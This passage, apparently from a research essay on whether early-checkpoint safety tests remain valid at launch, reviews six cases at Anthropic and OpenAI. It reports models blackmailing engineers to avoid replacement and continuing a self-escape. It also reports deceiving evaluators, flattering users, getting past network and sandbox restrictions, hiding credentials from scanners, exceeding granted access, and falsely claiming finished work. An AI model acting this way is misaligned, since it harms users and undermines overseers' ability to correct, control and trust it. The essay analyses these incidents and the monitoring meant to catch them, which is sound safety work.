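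In other ways, the experiments may understate the effect of late training. Developers run reinforcement learning for far longer than 24 steps, and more capable models may find loopholes that nobody planted. Ordinary training can also go wrong unintentionally, as it did in 2025 when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users.

My best guess is that normal late training changes many behaviour scores a little and only occasionally creates a serious new fault. Even small changes are a good reason to repeat every automated behaviour test on the final model, which would add days rather than weeks to the wait. The developer could skip repeating expert red-teaming unless the late training included new tasks or a comparison of the earlier and final versions showed something unexpected.

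## Cases in which early results were overturned, missed a fault or stopped training

Most of the training experiments used models that researchers were trying to make faulty. For models that companies meant to use or sell, the evidence comes from six published cases at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one, later training seems to have removed an alarming fault. In three, the test results were reassuring, but a fault appeared once people began using the model. In the other two, the company held a model back because of worrying test results.

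### An alarming result that later training removed

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage, in case its own staff had missed something. Apollo put the snapshot in invented situations and usually told it to pursue some goal "at any cost".

The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. The snapshot sometimes kept up its deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Apollo doubted these efforts would have worked and did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

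Anthropic's staff had seen much the same thing and attributed most of it to excessive obedience. The snapshot would follow almost any instruction that a developer placed at the start of a conversation. In simulations, it agreed to shop for stolen identities and even weapons-grade nuclear material. While looking for the cause, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful instructions of this kind. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission fully explained the problem, and it had to change its training in several other ways.

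The changes made the model much less obedient. In one test, a developer instructed the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

The evidence about deception is weaker because Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like its other launched models. But Anthropic had attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to obedience, and only repeating the same tests would have shown how much of the behavior that obedience didn't explain was still present. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls it a strange choice not to bring Apollo back for the final model, but thinks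 it far worse that other companies neither admit such risks nor do much about them.

Early testing also exposed a mistake in the pretraining data. One checkpoint sometimes behaved as though it were a character from Anthropic's earlier experiments on deceptive AI, because the data contained about 150,000 published transcripts of those experiments. Extra training removed most of this behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on the same experiments, because the model had been trained on the transcripts.

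Other faults remained at launch. When a scenario made it appear that the model had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers, the model generally continued the escape. Anthropic began training against this behavior only very late, and it was still largely present in the final model. The final model also attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario, in which engineers planned to replace it with a more capable system that shared its values. Anthropic launched the model anyway, partly because it trusted its security to prevent a real escape and partly because the model rarely behaved this way in ordinary use.

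Anthropic does not give the date of Apollo's test or say that the repairs delayed the launch, though it would probably have lost more time if it had discovered after training that the dataset was missing.

### Reassuring results that missed a fault

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI evaluated its combined update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, before launching it, so the problem with the update was not an outdated checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them in one model, and then evaluate that model for launch.

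The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and nobody identified the fault as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it and chose to launch the update despite the testers' concerns.

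The model then flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

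A developer that tests the parts of an update early can therefore be wrong to assume that the whole will behave the same way. The user trial had a different weakness. It measured ratings and preferences, which are close to what the new reward had trained the model to obtain, so a flattering model was likely to do well. A confirmation test can fail in the same way if it scores the model on what the late training rewarded.

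OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was public for four or five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Before that, it had mostly used its tests of deception and false statements to track progress, so a bad score might not have stopped an update. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first. These steps could lengthen the wait before a launch.

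The company had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is a reason to be cautious about rules that let developers reuse old results whenever they consider a change incremental.

#### Claude Mythos Preview's 24-hour review

In February 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was ready for Anthropic's staff to use. Staff could use previous models as soon as a snapshot had done well enough in the tests run during training. This model looked so capable that Anthropic first kept it out of its coding tools for 24 hours while a small group examined it.

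A team drawn from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They included:

- a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a second version that suppressed internal signs of evaluation awareness;
- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities;
- a replay of a week's real coding requests from staff, to see how the model would have handled them;
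- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

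Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents from internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it shut down all the similar ones that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted a colleague's internal code on a public website. It also searched for login credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. In rare cases, it broke a rule and tried to hide having done so. Anthropic says the 24-hour review caught none of the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only through monitored use.

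Some of this behaviour was too rare for a short review to find reliably. The attempts at concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester who examined 10,000 interactions would have about a 10% chance of seeing an example, and would need to examine about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The faults also tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated auditor struggled to imitate. Only a few people had access during the review, which reduced the danger but also limited the variety of work they could try. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

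In a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around network restrictions to download something useful in about 0.05% of its attempts at tasks, and succeeded in about 0.01%. Researchers had noticed related forms of cheating during training, but they did not know whether the model would do the same in real work.

The behaviour tests were accurate in one respect. All the versions staff used seemed less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on every measure of what the model tends to do. The added danger came from the model's greater skill and from the freedom staff gave it because it was so reliable. A test that counts bad actions can therefore show improvement even as each bad action does more harm.

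Staff use exposed the faults early enough to train against them, and Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It has seen no equally severe misbehaviour in the final model, though the model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

Outside testers also worked on early versions, although the system card's general rule is that results come from the final snapshot. One early snapshot completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic could reasonably apply that result to the final model, because later training usually adds skill.

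The review delayed internal use by one day. Anthropic does not say how much of the six weeks between internal use and the limited launch in April went into repairing the faults. In a later retrospective, its staff recommended rehearsing the tests on an even earlier snapshot to find technical problems. Finding them early lets the team spend more of the 24 hours on testing. A rehearsal is also a particularly safe use of an early checkpoint, because it only has to show whether the tests run properly, so it doesn't matter if the scores are soon out of date.

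#### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI said this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company let some staff use it under monitoring and saw failures that its existing tests had not captured.

On one occasion, staff had the model look for faster ways to train a small language model, a task taken from a public competition. They told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat service, but it followed the competition's rules, under which entrants submit results on a public website. Its working environment was supposed to block outside access, so it spent about an hour looking for a weakness and then submitted its results. Earlier models had given up when access was blocked. On another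 occasion, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI stopped internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, since one that checks each action separately can miss actions that look harmless individually but cause harm together.

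OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI already knew about the faults it replayed. Later use provides stronger evidence, since the company saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after staff regained limited access.

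OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted or whether it delayed a launch. The company quickly closed the public submission but could not undo all of its effects, because other competitors had already read it and six later record-breaking entries cited the model's idea.

These failures and those of Mythos Preview happened because both companies tested their models mainly on shorter or simpler work than staff later gave them. Repeating the tests on a later checkpoint would probably have produced the same reassuring results.

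### Results that held a model back

#### GPT-6 Astra

Testing a model can itself cause harm, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In response, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then gradually allowed this work to resume. Astra, which OpenAI was training at the time, was not involved in the incident, but OpenAI soon became concerned about it for a separate reason.

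The main events came within four weeks of one another:

- On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
- On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for launch. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller pieces of work.
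- On 28 August it restarted the largest run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.
- On 3 September it began the rollout.

OpenAI's announcements do not identify the checkpoint behind the first warning, but later evidence supported the result. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and discovered two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

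Acting on an uncertain result gave OpenAI 25 days to strengthen its protections before it had a firm answer. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have done much of that work afterwards and probably delayed the launch further. If the warning had been wrong, the company would have imposed some of those restrictions unnecessarily.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not give an original launch date, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The two-week pause followed the July incident, so the test results do not account for all of the lost time. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back would not have directly delayed this launch.

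OpenAI's tests of Astra's behaviour were much more reassuring than its cyber results. In one test, inspired by the July incident, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the protections used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, and a good score in one situation is weak evidence about behaviour in another.

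#### The cost of protecting an unfinished model

A company needs to contain a dangerous model while testing it before launch. OpenAI says stronger security took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives a figure for monitoring but no total.

For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it also monitors all other uses that involve tools. Small detectors scan the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

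That percentage applies only to the part of the work that involves running the model, not to the whole training budget. It also leaves out engineers' time and the value of research that had to wait. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside customers when it launched Astra, again at "significant compute cost", so launching sooner would not have avoided the expense.

These costs weaken the case for running the full set of tests on many checkpoints. But a company that trains this kind of model with reinforcement learning already has to run it with tools, so it needs most of the same protections even if it leaves the formal tests until the end. Testing early then mainly adds the cost of running and monitoring the tests.

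#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch in late September after internal tests. News reports do not specify whether the version that failed was a finished model or a checkpoint from a training run still in progress.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving a false account of what it had or had not done. It also went beyond the work users had authorised and used outside tools without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating with users.

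The model had improved in another way, becoming less inclined to give up when a task got difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and safety. Training for persistence late in the process could therefore invalidate an earlier test of whether the model stays within its instructions. OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-6.1 checkpoints that would show whether this happened.

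OpenAI kept the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company therefore did not have to repeat pretraining.

On 20 September, a different model got past network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert met OpenAI's 30-minute target. For the most serious alerts, the company also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the response was slow. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and any use of tools for its most capable models until it had added more precautions.

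An interruption like this stops early testing as well as training. A developer that had planned to finish its slow tests before a run ended would have to wait for permission to continue them, even though the model would not change in the meantime.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so Astra arrived two and a half to seven weeks later than the cancelled model would have. The suspension of training may account for some of that gap. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

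The new model was at least as dangerous if misused. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on a Russian-language news site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and was OpenAI's first public model to reach High for improving AI itself. It also reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters. Stronger safeguards could make the model safer to use without correcting the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests of honesty and authority to know whether OpenAI had corrected those faults.

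### Direction of error, and why the cases cannot give a rate

The table sorts the cases by how the early result compared with later evidence.

| Case | Direction of error | Likely reason | Effect on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Too alarming for the final model, as far as Anthropic could tell | Later training changed the model | No stated delay |
| GPT-4o update | Too reassuring | No test for sycophancy | Withdrawn within days |
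| Claude Mythos Preview | Too reassuring | Rare faults, long tasks and a one-day review | One-day wait before internal use |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Too reassuring | Tests designed for shorter tasks | Internal access paused for an unstated time |
| GPT-6 Astra | None known in the cyber result | Later tests confirmed it | Parts of development and launch delayed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | The model never launched | October launch cancelled |

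Opus 4 is the only clear case in which late training made an early result wrong, and in that case the model had improved. In the three cases where tests were too reassuring, the main problem was what the tests measured, and a confirmation test would not have fixed that.

These six cases can't be used to estimate how often early results go out of date (one of the six) or are too reassuring (half of them). Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish a count of all the checkpoints they have tested, and they rarely write about early results that hold up until launch. The cases are mostly surprises at those two companies, because most other developers don't publish detailed accounts of their failures.

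False alarms are also harder to notice than missed faults. Users or staff may run into a fault that a test missed, but when a test is too alarming, the developer retrains the model or cancels the launch, and nobody learns how the original would have behaved in use. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, might have caused serious trouble or very little. False alarms may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest. Faults subtle enough to escape both the tests and the users would also be missing from the record.

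Developers also change the model in response to early results. Anthropic repaired Opus 4 after seeing them, so the final model differs from the snapshot because of a deliberate correction as well as ordinary training. Without those results, the fault might have remained. When a developer keeps training until a model passes, the pass is weaker evidence, as nostalgebraist argued. These cases therefore cannot give a value for v, the chance in the waiting-time formula that late changes alter an important answer.

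GPT-4o comes closest to having a usable total of updates. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the observed withdrawal rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%. The rate counts only faults bad enough for OpenAI to reverse a launch.
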